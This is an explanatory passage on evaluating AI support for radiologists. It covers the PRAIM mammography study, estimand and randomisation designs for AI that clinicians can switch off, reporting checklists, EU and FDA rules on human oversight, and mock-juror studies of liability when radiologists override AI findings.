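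Such switching would leave the control group with more than its share of large and aggressive cancers. After weighting, grade 3 cancers, the most aggressive type, were 28.7% less common in the AI group (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 48.4%). Tumours over 20 mm were 9% less common, but that difference was not significant. AI could also produce this pattern by catching cancers earlier, or the pattern could be due to chance, given the many subgroups. If switching is the explanation, PRAIM's estimate of AI's benefit is too low.

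Other evidence, however, suggests that the comparison may overstate the AI's benefit. The AI scored every mammogram in both groups, and radiologists could not change the scores. Among untagged examinations, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group scored high enough to trigger the safety net. Highly suspicious mammograms were thus about 12% more common among the AI group's untagged examinations, which would raise its detection rate whether or not the AI helped. Adjusting for reader set may have removed this difference, since some sites see more cancer than others. Comparing the trigger rates after weighting would show whether it did.

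The control group wasn't entirely free of AI either. A radiologist who finished the tagged examinations and then opened the rest in the usual software knew that the AI had not classified any of the remaining ones as normal. That may have made the radiologist more alert, which would again make the AI's benefit look smaller than it was.

All of these judgements involve a company with an interest in the result. Eisemann and colleagues disclose that Vara funded the study and helped design it, collect and interpret the data, and write the paper. Three of the 14 authors were Vara employees with stock options, including Bunk, one of the two lead authors. Five others were radiologists who took part in the study as Vara's customers, and the senior author, Alexander Katalinic, had received consulting and speaker fees from the company. Two University of Lübeck researchers with no declared conflicts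 did the statistical analysis, and two Vara employees reviewed it. This doesn't make the result wrong, but it would be considerably more convincing if an independent team reanalysed the public data.

*PRAIM*, a summary by the company Vara, goes further than the study it describes. It states that detection still improved "even without a radiologist reviewing" the examinations tagged normal, but radiologists did review them. The claim comes from a hypothetical calculation that removes everything radiologists found in those examinations and still gives 16.7% more cancers than in the control group. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms exactly as before. But cancer would be more than twice as common among those mammograms, and prevalence changes how people read.

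### What radiologists did with the safety-net alerts

The safety net provides evidence that doesn't depend on comparing cases read with and without AI. An alert appeared only after a radiologist had called a mammogram unsuspicious, so the software recorded the radiologist's first opinion and then their response to the AI.

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough to trigger the safety net. No alert appeared for 1,726 of them because the radiologist had already found the mammogram suspicious. Alerts appeared for the other 2,233, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, or 48%. Consensus conferences recalled 541 of the women whose alerts were accepted, and 204 of those recalled (38%) had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

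Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise", which is probably true of many but not all. A second radiologist also read each mammogram, and one suspicious reading was enough for a consensus conference. Radiologists who know that an alert will catch their mistakes may also be quicker to call a mammogram unsuspicious. Still, 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0 per 1,000. Self-selection can't have produced these reversals, so they make a real benefit much more believable, even if its exact size is uncertain.

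It is harder to tell how selective the radiologists were, because nobody knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that no cancers went undetected among the women whose alerts the radiologists accepted.

| Cancers among rejected alerts | Correct alerts accepted | False alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 of 204 (100%) | 873 of 2,029 (43%) |
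| 50 | 204 of 254 (80%) | 873 of 1,979 (44%) |
| 219 | 204 of 423 (48%) | 873 of 1,810 (48%) |

If the rejected alerts included 219 missed cancers, the radiologists did no better than if they had accepted alerts at random. That would mean 19% of the rejected alerts were for women with cancer, a higher share than among the women recalled in the AI group. This seems unlikely, so the radiologists were probably selective, but the published figures are compatible with anything from a handful of missed cancers to well over a hundred. The consensus conferences decided against recall for another 536 alerts that radiologists had accepted, and the number of cancers missed among those is also uncertain.

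The "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss a small number of cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged examinations. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The 16 missing cancers could be omission errors by radiologists who trusted the tag, though the numbers are small and the comparison is unadjusted. Even if the tag caused all 16 misses, the safety net could have helped radiologists find many times that number of additional cancers.

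### The missing follow-up

Some women whose radiologist rejected an alert will since have had an interval cancer, or one found at the next screening. Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate this after two to three years. More than three years have passed since the study's last mammograms, but neither results on interval cancers nor a detailed critique of the study's methods appears to have been published. The University of Lübeck's *PRAIM* page lists the project as completed in April 2025, with the original article as its only publication. *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes*, a systematic review, notes that follow-up of interval cancers is also incomplete in several datasets.

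The follow-up matters because finding more cancers doesn't always help patients. PRAIM's AI group had one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, and 0.6 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, which was not statistically significant. If the AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screenings.

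The nearest evidence is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, so radiologists' preferences could not affect who was in each group. The trial used AI differently, to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. According to the systematic review, cancer detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial supports PRAIM's finding that AI increases detection, but leaves open whether it makes interval cancers rarer.

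In PRAIM, interval cancers would also help to test the weighting. If the weighted groups were alike, the cancers found at screening and between screenings should total about the same in each, apart from cancers that the AI caught years early or that would never have caused symptoms. A clearly higher total in the AI group would suggest that its women had more cancer to begin with.

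## How a clinical trial should handle AI that readers can switch off

In PRAIM, radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI, so the researchers had to correct for those choices to make a fair comparison. Randomising which patients' clinicians can use the AI avoids most of that work. But clinicians with access will still leave it off in some cases, and researchers have to decide before the trial how to count those cases.

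Drug trials have a similar problem when patients stop taking their tablets. Drug regulators and companies agreed on a way to handle it in 2019, in the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) guideline E9(R1).

### Switching off as an intercurrent event

The guideline is built around the estimand, the exact effect that a trial sets out to measure. *The estimands framework*, a guide to the guideline by Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), lists the five parts of an estimand: the patients, the treatments compared, the outcome, the way of summarising the difference, and the handling of intercurrent events. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) defines an intercurrent event as one that happens after treatment starts and affects what the outcome means or whether it exists.

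Switching off the AI fits this definition because the clinician does it after receiving access, and it changes what can be concluded about the AI from a correct or missed diagnosis. The trial still has a diagnosis to analyse when the AI was off, so statisticians don't have to fill one in as they would if the data were missing.

ICH E9(R1) was written for medicines, so applying it to a switch on a screen extends its scope. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* sets a precedent by applying it to treatments delivered over the internet. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out a further complication for AI trials in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. The clinician receives the AI's help, but the patient has the outcome, and the same clinician makes the choice repeatedly.

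The guideline allows researchers to include an event's reason or timing in its definition. A trial of AI that clinicians can switch off should at least distinguish between output the clinician never opened, output the clinician saw and then hid, and software that failed to run.

### Several answers from one trial

In a hypothetical trial, clinicians have access to an AI for a randomly chosen half of patients. When they have access, they open it only in the cases they find doubtful, which are half of the total. In doubtful cases, clinicians are right 76% of the time without access and 80% with it. In the other cases, they are right 84% of the time with or without access. Overall accuracy is therefore 80% without access and 82% with it.

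ICH E9(R1) describes five strategies for handling an intercurrent event, and three of them ask useful questions about this trial.

| Strategy | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How much does access change accuracy, however clinicians use it? | +2 points |
| Hypothetical | How much would accuracy change if the AI stayed on in every case? | Unknown |
| Principal stratum | How much does accuracy change in cases where clinicians would open the AI if they had it? | +4 points |

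The treatment policy strategy gives the effect of availability. It includes every case and treats switching off as part of having the AI.

The hypothetical strategy cannot be used to get an answer here because nobody saw the AI output in the straightforward cases. The output might have helped a little or misled clinicians who were already right. Kahan and colleagues advise researchers to specify how the imagined situation would come about. Clinicians might behave differently if the software had no off switch than if they had chosen to open it every time. A trial can create the first situation by including a group with an always-on display.

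A principal stratum is a group defined by what would happen under each treatment. Here it consists of the doubtful cases in both trial arms, but nobody can identify those cases in the arm without AI access.

Selecting cases by whether the AI was on distorts estimates of its effect, because clinicians opened it in harder cases. Within the group that had access, clinicians were right in 80% of cases with the AI on and 84% with it off, so the AI seems to lower accuracy by 4 percentage points. A per-protocol analysis would compare the cases with the AI on (80%) to all cases in the group without access (80%) and show no effect. Per-protocol analyses are nonetheless common. *Non-adherence in randomised controlled trials* (Mostazir, Buckman and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 56% of trials published between 1991 and 2015 reported one.

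The other two strategies suit this problem poorly. A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, for example by counting every case with the AI off as a failure. This would cut accuracy in the group with access to 40%. Kahan and colleagues advise against a composite strategy when the event can happen in only one group. A while-on-treatment strategy uses outcomes from before the event, but a single reading has only one outcome. This strategy might suit a study of clinicians who abandon the software after several months.

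### Which question each decision-maker needs answered

A hospital that intends to let clinicians switch the AI off mainly needs to know the effect of making it available, whether or not they use it, because that is the effect the hospital will get. The trial also has to resemble the hospital's own clinics. If the researchers kept reminding clinicians to leave the AI on and the hospital won't, it should expect a smaller effect. A hospital considering removing the switch needs a trial with a group in which the AI is always on.

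Regulators also have reason to start with the effect of availability. ICH warns in its 2021 training slides that some treatment effects can't be estimated reliably and that some are less acceptable for regulatory decisions. The treatment policy strategy, which estimates the effect of availability, needs the fewest assumptions.

However, a harmful product can pass a non-inferiority trial, which tries to show that a new method is not much worse than the old one, if the trial measures only the effect of availability. The European Medicines Agency warns that stopping treatment can make two groups look more alike than the treatments are. Suppose an AI lowers accuracy by 4 points whenever clinicians open it, and they open it in half of cases. Overall accuracy falls by only 2 points, so the product could pass a test that allows a loss of 3 points. A regulator should therefore also ask for the effect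 of use.

A developer needs to know both the product's effect when clinicians use it and how often they use it. An average gain of 2 points could come from a 4-point effect in half of cases or a 2-point effect in all of them. The developer might respond to the first result by working on whatever makes clinicians switch the product off, and to the second by working on the model itself.

These pairings are inferences from the general purpose of each strategy, and patients may disagree with them. In *Tools to help patients and other stakeholders' input*, Hindley, Hartley and colleagues (2026) argue that patients, clinicians and policymakers should help choose the strategy. The paper provides a video, an infographic and an editable slide for that discussion, but no way to settle disagreements. Patients usually can't decide whether their radiologist opens the AI, so the effect of making it available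 is probably closest to what they would want to know when choosing a hospital.

### Calculating the effect of use

If access changes nothing in the cases where clinicians leave the AI off, the whole effect of availability must come from the cases where they use it. Then

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of availability}}{\text{difference in use}}$$

The difference in use is the share of cases read with AI in the group with access, minus the share in the group without access. In the invented trial, a 2-point gain at 50% use implies an effect of 2 / 0.5 = 4 points. If clinicians without official access had used the AI in 10% of cases and those with access in 60%, the difference would still be 50 points and the implied effect would still be 4 points.

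Statisticians call the result the complier average causal effect. It applies only to the cases in which access makes clinicians use the AI, so a developer can't advertise the 4 points as the gain from using the AI on everyone.

Mostazir and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this method to seven trials of treatments for depression. In one of them, IPCRESS, 61% of patients offered cognitive behavioural therapy took up enough of it to count as following the treatment. The offer lowered depression scores by 7.04 points. Dividing that reduction by 0.61 gives about 11.5 points, close to Mostazir and colleagues' estimate of 11.41 for patients who followed the treatment. A per-protocol analysis gave 7.47.

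The larger estimate was also less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 16.4 points for the treatment itself, compared with 4.0 to 10.1 for the offer. Dividing by the difference in use increases the uncertainty along with the effect, so it can't make up for a trial that was too small.

### Why the formula can fail for switchable AI

The formula requires random assignment. It also assumes that no clinician would use the AI only when denied access to it, which is rarely a concern. The assumption that access affects accuracy only through use is harder to satisfy. *Instrumental Variable methods to target Hypothetical Estimands with longitudinal repeated measures data* (2024) states the equivalent condition for drug trials, that assignment can affect the outcome only through adherence.

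Unlike a drug that is never taken, AI that stays off may still make a clinician search less carefully or lose skill. Suppose access lowers accuracy by 1 point in the half of cases where clinicians leave the AI off. The effect of availability then falls from 2 points to 1.5. Dividing that by the share of cases in which clinicians use the AI (0.5) gives an estimated effect of use of 3 points, although the true effect is still 4. If having the AI available instead made clinicians more alert in the cases where they left it off, the estimate would be too high.

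The formula also requires an accurate record of use. Suppose clinicians see the AI output in 75% of cases but hide it again in a third of those, so the AI is on at the end of 50% of cases. If the software logs only the final state of the display, dividing a 2-point overall gain by 50% gives a gain of 4 points per case with AI. Cases in which the clinician saw the output and then hid it should also count, because a highlight can still influence a clinician after it is hidden. Including them reduces the estimate to 2.7 points.

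Even a perfect log of when radiologists open the AI viewer can omit some of their exposure to the AI's output. In PRAIM, the list of waiting examinations showed part of that output to radiologists who never opened the viewer. A trial that relies on the formula needs to remove such hints or count them as use.

*Connecting Instrumental Variable methods for causal inference to the Estimand Framework* (2020) explains that similar methods can estimate hypothetical effects. For switchable AI, the simplest version would assume that the AI would help as much in cases where clinicians leave it off as in cases where they use it. That assumption is false if clinicians are good at choosing the cases where the AI helps more.

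### Low use and sample size

Low use makes the effect of availability smaller, and a smaller effect needs a much bigger trial. For an outcome such as a correct diagnosis, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where *p* is the share of correct diagnoses and *d* is the difference the trial should be able to detect. This gives the trial an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample.

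Take an AI that raises accuracy by 4 points in the cases where clinicians use it, starting from 80%.

| Share of cases in which clinicians use the AI | Effect of availability | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 points | 1,600 |
| 50% | 2 points | 6,400 |
| 25% | 1 point | 25,600 |

Cancer screening trials need many participants because cancer is rare. If an AI raised detection from 5 to 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a trial would need about 88,000 women per group if clinicians always used it, and about 330,000 if they used it in half of the examinations. Researchers should therefore measure use in a pilot before they fix the sample size. They could also train clinicians to use the AI more, but then the result would apply only to hospitals that provide the same training.

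### Randomising by patient, clinician or site

Randomising access patient by patient is the most efficient design. Every clinician works both with and without access, so differences between clinicians largely cancel out. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out a framework for comparing people alone, people with AI and AI alone, in which each case is randomised to include or withhold the AI's recommendation.

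The weakness of this design is that clinicians carry their habits from one case to the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a trial in which a US judge saw a computer's risk score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might ignore a score available for only half of them, but follow one that came with every case. They argue that the threshold for a warning and the tool's error rate can also change how far people follow it, so the experimenters' choices affect the behaviour they are trying to measure.

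Wang and Baiocchi calculate how large the resulting error could be. In one of their models, people follow the AI more and more as they get used to it, whether or not it is right. In a long trial that randomises each case, the estimated benefit is then off by

$$-(1-p)(2a-1)\beta$$

Here *p* is the share of cases with AI, *a* is the share of AI outputs that are right, and *β* is how much more often people follow the AI once they are used to having it in every case. If the AI is right 90% of the time and *β* is 20 percentage points, this habit adds 18 correct answers and 2 wrong ones per 100 cases, a net gain of 16 points. If only half of the cases have AI, the habit is half as strong, so the trial measures a gain of 8 points and underestimates the benefit by 8.

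Randomising each case can also make the AI look better than it would be in full use, if false alarms gradually lead people to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them medical, and found that only 51 took changing behaviour into account.

If the trial randomises clinicians instead, each one always or never has access to the AI, so habits develop as they would in practice. However, each case then adds less information, because results from the same clinician tend to be similar. For example, if 20 clinicians read 200 cases each and 2% of the variation in accuracy comes from differences between clinicians, the standard formula for clustered trials shows that the 4,000 cases are equivalent to about 800 independent ones.

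Colleagues also influence each other, particularly if they share a list of cases or meet to discuss them. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites when this is likely. This design most closely matches a hospital's decision about whether to buy the AI, but it needs many sites. Even the Veterans Affairs colonoscopy study, with 139 facilities, had to deal with baseline differences between its two groups.

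### Starting and stopping access at random times

Wang and Baiocchi recommend a more ambitious design, the stepped double wedge. Some clinicians always have the AI and some never do. The rest either start without it and gain it, or start with it and lose it, at randomly chosen times. Researchers can then compare clinicians who handle cases in the same week but have different histories of AI access.

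The table gives invented results for one such week.

| Earlier cases | Current case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 80% |
| Without AI | With AI | 84% |
| With AI | With AI | 82% |
| With AI | Without AI | 79% |

Suppose an AI raises accuracy by 4 points when clinicians first use it, but the gain settles at 2 points once they are used to it. Suppose also that clinicians who lose the AI after long use do 1 point worse than those who never had it, which would be evidence of lost skill. A conventional trial would report only the 2-point gain. Wang and Baiocchi note that a benefit can fade because clinicians follow the AI too readily or because they start ignoring it, and they suggest interviews to find out which.

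A comparison group of clinicians who never have access to the AI also shows what would have changed without it. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed, the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled as radiologists became less likely to reject the AI's findings. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall in the rejection rate came from familiarity with the AI and how much from workload. The fall also took about a year, so a three-month trial could end before clinicians' habits settle.

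The design needs many clinicians. To estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising each case, in a simulation where people increasingly follow the AI, it needed at least 175 people if habits had a strong influence and about 3,700 if they had a weak one. Wang and Baiocchi therefore suggest that researchers running small trials consider randomising clinicians to always or never have the AI. Their calculations cover AI that researchers show or hide. For AI that clinicians can switch off, the natural extension is to randomise access and let them decide when to use it.

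### A reader study with three arms

None of these trials can show whether the switch itself helps, because everyone with access to the AI can switch it off. A reader study could test this by comparing three conditions: no AI, AI that is always on, and AI that readers can switch on or off. No guideline describes this design, but it follows from ordinary trial methods.

The difference between free choice and no AI is the effect of making AI available. The difference between always-on AI and no AI is the effect of AI when clinicians can't avoid it. The difference between free choice and always-on AI is the value of the switch, which recent studies have not measured. In the free-choice condition, the display should be off at the start so that readers decide before they see the output.

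Each reader should read a third of the cases under each condition, with the thirds rotating between readers so that every case is read under all three. Having every reader read every case three times would require fewer cases, but readers could remember them, which could affect the results. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analyses chest X-ray readings by 227 radiologists in three designs. In one design, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then reread them with it, so any improvement combines the effect of the AI with that of a second reading.

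The switch may improve accuracy only slightly. In the earlier invented example of a clinician who was good at choosing when to look, free choice gained 57.6 correct diagnoses per 1,000 and always-on AI gained 48. Detecting that difference, about 1 percentage point, would take more than 20,000 readings per condition if all the readings were independent. Comparing the same cases under different conditions reduces that number, but a typical reader study, with five or six readers and 160 images, would still be unlikely to detect the difference. A reader study also can't show how often busy clinicians would open the AI, or whether they would open it for the same kinds of case as in the study.

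### Planting errors at a realistic rate

A reader study can measure automation bias directly by including cases where researchers know the AI is wrong. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a pilot study with deliberate errors in some of the AI's draft reports. Radiologists did not make significantly more mistakes with those drafts, but the study was too small to show that they reliably caught the errors.

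Planting extra AI errors in a trial yields more information from each reader, but readers who keep seeing the AI fail may stop trusting it, as Raji and Liu's work implies. The study then measures how they treat a bad tool. Keeping errors at the product's real rate avoids this but requires a larger study. If the product is wrong in 5% of cases, a set of 200 contains 10 wrong outputs. Twenty readers would produce 200 readings of those outputs, but these would all come from the same 10 cases.

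Researchers should plant wrong AI outputs only in simulations, because doing so in live care would put patients at risk. Errors the product has actually made are better than invented ones, because real errors tend to occur where the image or the history is confusing. The case set should also have a realistic balance of false alarms and missed findings.

### Randomised encouragement

Many hospitals already have the AI and won't take it away from half of their clinicians for a trial. They can randomise encouragement instead. All clinicians keep access, and randomly chosen ones receive a reminder, a short training session or a display that is easier to open.

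Suppose the reminder raises use from 40% to 60% of cases, and accuracy rises by 0.8 points. The formula gives an estimated accuracy gain of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 points from using the AI. This estimate applies only to cases in which the clinician opened the AI because of the reminder, so it leaves out clinicians who would always or never open it.

The design has two serious drawbacks. Since the reminder changes use by only 20 percentage points, the trial needs 25 times as many cases as one that compares constant use with none. The encouragement must also affect accuracy only through use of the AI. A reminder to "check carefully for small nodules" would break this requirement, because it could improve accuracy even if nobody opened the software. Encouragement designs are standard in other fields, but using them for AI that readers can switch off is again an inference from general methods.

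### What the software should log

Under the European Medicines Agency's text, researchers should collect data on whether and when intercurrent events occur. For AI that clinicians can switch off, they would need a time-stamped record of each case.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The clinician's first reading, before any AI output appears | Counting how often the AI changed an answer, and in which direction |
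| Every change to the display, with its time | Telling output that nobody opened from output that someone saw and hid |
| The AI output, even when nobody sees it | Checking whether clinicians skip the AI when it is wrong |
| The final decision and the patient's outcome, in every case | Measuring the effect of availability |

Researchers are most likely to overlook the AI's output when clinicians leave it switched off. Wang and Baiocchi recommend running the software silently in those cases and storing the recommendation it would have shown. Without that record, researchers can count how often clinicians left the AI off, but they can't tell whether those clinicians avoided bad advice or missed good advice.

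Asking clinicians to record their own reading before they see the AI's output can change how they use the AI. If the product won't require this first reading in practice, researchers could ask for it in a random sample of cases and compare those with the rest to see whether it made a difference. It would also help to let clinicians give a reason with one click when they switch the AI off, such as false alarms or lack of time, although busy clinicians may click whatever is quickest.

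### What the reporting guidelines cover

CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, is the main checklist for reporting randomised trials of AI. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) sets out its 14 items in full. Researchers should state the software version, the output, how the output contributed to decisions, and what they found about performance errors. The item on human-AI interaction covers how people handle the AI's input data and what expertise they need, but not switching the AI off. No item covers how often clinicians used, ignored or hid the output.

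SPIRIT-AI is the companion checklist for trial protocols, so researchers should address its items on interaction and decision-making before the trial begins. DECIDE-AI, which covers small early studies in live care, is the closest fit for a product that clinicians can switch off. Researchers following it should report how often clinicians used the AI, how often they agreed with it and why they departed from its recommendations. In the United States, under FDA guidance on reader studies of computer-aided detection, manufacturers should test a device with its intended users and as its instructions describe, which presumably means giving readers the switch if the product has one.

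The general checklist for randomised trials does not require estimands either. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports that a proposal to include them did not reach consensus, but it explains the concept for researchers who want to use it.

Ko and colleagues checked 74 reports of randomised trials of generative AI in medicine against CONSORT-AI. Nearly all of the reports were about language models. For some of the items, the table gives the share of reports that covered them fully.

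| Item | Fully reported |
|---|---|
| Output of the AI | 94.6% |
| How the output contributed to decisions | 51.5% |
| Performance errors | 36.5% |
| Human-AI interaction in handling input | 33.8% |
| Software version | 23.0% |
| How input was acquired and selected | 12.2% |
| Handling of poor-quality input | 0% |

Some of these figures make the reporting look worse than it was, because a report counted as complete only if it answered every question under an item. On average, reports answered 69% of the questions about human-AI interaction. In addition, most of the trials tested tools for patients or the public. All 23 reports on tools for clinicians fully explained how the output contributed to decisions, compared with 6 of 38 on tools for lay people.

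Failing to report performance errors and software version is more worrying when the AI is optional. A trial that doesn't analyse the AI's errors can't show whether clinicians filtered them out. With language models, unlike image software, each physician writes their own question and may receive a different answer, so the log for an optional chatbot needs to include both the question and the reply.

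Only nine of the 74 reports cited CONSORT-AI. Those nine fully covered 64% of the items that applied to them, compared with 47% in the other reports. But a report on a trial of switchable AI could meet every item without giving the share of cases in which the AI was on. Without that figure, no one could tell whether the tool had little effect or clinicians seldom switched it on.

Researchers should also describe the switch, including whether the display was on or off by default. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a trial provides evidence only for the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that it tested. If a developer tests a display that is off by default and later ships an update that turns it on by default, clinicians will see the output in many cases where they would not have asked for it, and the trial will no longer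 show what the product does.

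## Legal duties and liability when a clinician overrides or switches off AI

Clinicians may hesitate to switch off the AI if they expect to be blamed for anything they then miss. Regulators can require software makers to include an off switch, but whether a doctor is liable for a bad outcome is a separate question, which in the United States a jury may decide.

### The power to override under the EU AI Act

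Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. Companies must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it safely. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, to reject or undo an output, and to choose "in any particular situation" not to use the system. These requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

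Article 14's phrase "in any particular situation" suggests a choice for each case, but the article doesn't clearly require an off switch on the clinician's screen. It lists not using the system and disregarding its output as alternatives, so a company could argue that an always-on display complies as long as clinicians can ignore it. The company may also leave some oversight measures to the hospital, which might use a written policy instead of a button. Switching off the display and ignoring it differ for diagnostic accuracy, because a radiologist who ignores a box on the image has still seen it.

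The duty on automation bias is weaker because a company only has to enable people to remain aware of the bias, not show that they follow fewer wrong outputs. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores despite their AI training. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a diagnosis.

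Article 14 does not bind medical devices yet. Most AI devices will count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them under EU device law, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The high-risk rules were due to apply to them from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed this by a year. That amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market, so some existing products may have longer.

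The rules could change again before then. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent, but the reform has not yet passed. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, so something like Article 14 may survive in device law.

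### Independent review under US guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first asks whether decision support software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts this software from the device rules if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not legally binding, explains how the agency interprets them. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January.

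The fourth criterion, which is the closest to Article 14, is that the maker must intend clinicians to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement. The FDA recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of how the algorithm works and how well it performed in testing, and noting any missing or unexpected patient data.

Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for that review. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives the example of software that predicts heart and circulation problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this software, but those rules apply if it predicts problems occurring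 in the next 24 hours.

The agency bases this on automation bias, which it expects to increase when a clinician must act urgently. It cites a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support for that claim. More recent evidence is less clear. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a countdown made experts rely on the AI slightly more but did not make them overturn correct readings more often.

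Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so mammography, polyp and aneurysm software remains a device no matter how well clinicians can review its output. The fourth criterion matters mainly for language models and other tools that work from written records.

The "independent review" criterion doesn't require clinicians to form an opinion before they see the recommendation. They can read the software's reasoning afterwards, and in the study from Seoul, better rationales made readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The criterion also gives clinicians no protection in court if they reject the advice.

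### How mock jurors judge an override

To win a malpractice suit, a patient has to show that the doctor breached a duty of care. Experts cited in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) say there are few precedents for how AI affects this in radiology. Researchers have therefore presented hypothetical cases to mock jurors.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues used two cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second.

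Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Bettelheim doesn't say by how much, so the percentages don't measure the effect of the AI's flag. Many people would probably side with a badly injured patient whatever the software had found. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when told the AI's error rate.

Another 2026 experiment from Bernstein's group, with 282 participants, varied the radiologist's routine. About 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. If the participants were split about evenly between the two versions, the 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. This gives radiologists a legal reason to record a reading before they look at the AI output, although the extra reading takes time and more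 than half of the participants still found a breach.

These cases were hypothetical. In a real trial, jurors hear expert witnesses and lawyers for both sides and then have to agree with each other, so the percentages don't measure a radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit. The general pattern is easier to believe, which is that overriding a correct flag looks bad and evidence of care helps.

The two missed-diagnosis cases also covered only overrides that turned out to be wrong. In the screening example at the start, with 1,048 flags, a careful radiologist rejected 90% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones, or about 895 correct overrides and 5 wrong ones. Only the 5 are likely to lead to a lawsuit over a missed cancer, and a jury would hear that the software found the cancer and the doctor dismissed it, but might never hear about the 895 correct overrides.

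It therefore matters which error rate the jury hears. The more relevant fact for a radiologist's defence is that about eighteen flags in nineteen are false. Jurors who hear only that the specificity is 90% could think that any given flag is 90% likely to be right.

None of the scenarios Bettelheim describes involved a radiologist who had switched the AI off. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as controlling the technology. An off switch makes that control more obvious, so it could increase the blame. But a radiologist who never opened the output hasn't dismissed a warning, which could reduce the blame. Adding a version of the case in which the AI stayed off would be a simple way to test which matters more to jurors.

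### When the AI result stays in the patient's file

The threat of a lawsuit is more likely to influence a reading if the clinician expects a record of the disagreement with the AI. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in an earlier experiment, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

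The first session had no AI. In the others, the radiologists thought they were testing different AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the outputs themselves and made 12 of them wrong. For one session they told the radiologists that the AI results would stay in the patient's file, and for another that the results would not be saved. The table shows how often the radiologists made the wrong decision on those 12 X-rays.

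| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary CT (8 false alarms) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Cancer not followed up (4 missed by the AI) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

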